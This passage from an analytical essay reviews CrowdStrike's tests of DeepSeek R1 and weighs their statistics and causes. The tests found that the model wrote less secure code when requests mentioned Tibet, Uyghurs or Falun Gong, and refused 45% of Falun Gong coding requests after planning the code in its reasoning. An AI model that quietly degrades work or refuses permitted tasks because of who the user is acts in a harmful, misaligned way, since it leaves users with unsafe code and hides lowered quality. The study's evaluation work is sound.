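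### Political triggers in coding tasks

Most attempts to measure how much slant harms users run into disagreement about what makes a good political answer. Computer code largely avoids this problem, because a program that lets strangers read its users' passwords is bad whatever anyone's politics. If a politically sensitive word in a request made the code worse, researchers could measure the damage without choosing a baseline or deciding which side was right. That would be the most direct evidence that political slant can lower quality.

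It would also be evidence that users who agree with the operator can be served worse. An engineer at a state-owned power company in Tibet may support Beijing's policies, but he still has to mention Tibet when he describes his project. If the word alone makes the code less secure, he will get less secure code despite his views.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, looked for this effect in R1. Its researchers ran the published model directly so that no filter on DeepSeek's website could interfere. They wrote 50 coding tasks and added short, irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the description, which gave 30,250 responses per model. Another AI model then rated how secure the code was.

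CrowdStrike found serious weaknesses in 19% of R1's programs when the request contained no trigger words, and in 27.2% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also reports that the code was significantly less secure when the request mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government bans.

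R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong outright, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning before refusing in its final reply, so lack of skill evidently wasn't the reason.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% protected passwords badly or not at all. The flaws were much less serious when the researchers asked for a football fan club's website.

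The refusals are strong evidence because the difference between 45% and almost none is far too large to be chance. The evidence on code quality is weaker. Each description produced 250 programs, so the Tibet result means 68 weak programs instead of about 48. If the programs were independent, a gap that large between two descriptions would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions compared with the baseline, chance alone should produce three or four such gaps. Chance is less likely to explain gaps for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong together, but CrowdStrike chose which results to describe in detail.

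The AI judge is another source of doubt. It agreed with a human expert about whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85 programs. Its mistakes could create a gap if they were more common for some descriptions than for others. For example, a program written for a Tibetan bank may contain the word "Tibet", which could have affected the judge's rating. Researchers could remove such words before the rating. CrowdStrike also sells protection against insecure software, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the test.

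The cause is uncertain even if the effect is real. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Party's line may have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this association then spread to unrelated tasks. But R1 could also have picked up the association from ordinary text, in which Tibet and the Uyghurs often appear alongside conflict and repression.

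To separate these explanations, researchers could train two copies of one model identically, except that only one receives political instruction, and give both the same coding tasks with and without the trigger words. If only the politically trained copy wrote worse code for Tibet, the political training would be the cause. The result would still apply to models whose operators have trained them to take a political line, not to a search engine that moves a tenant study down its results page.
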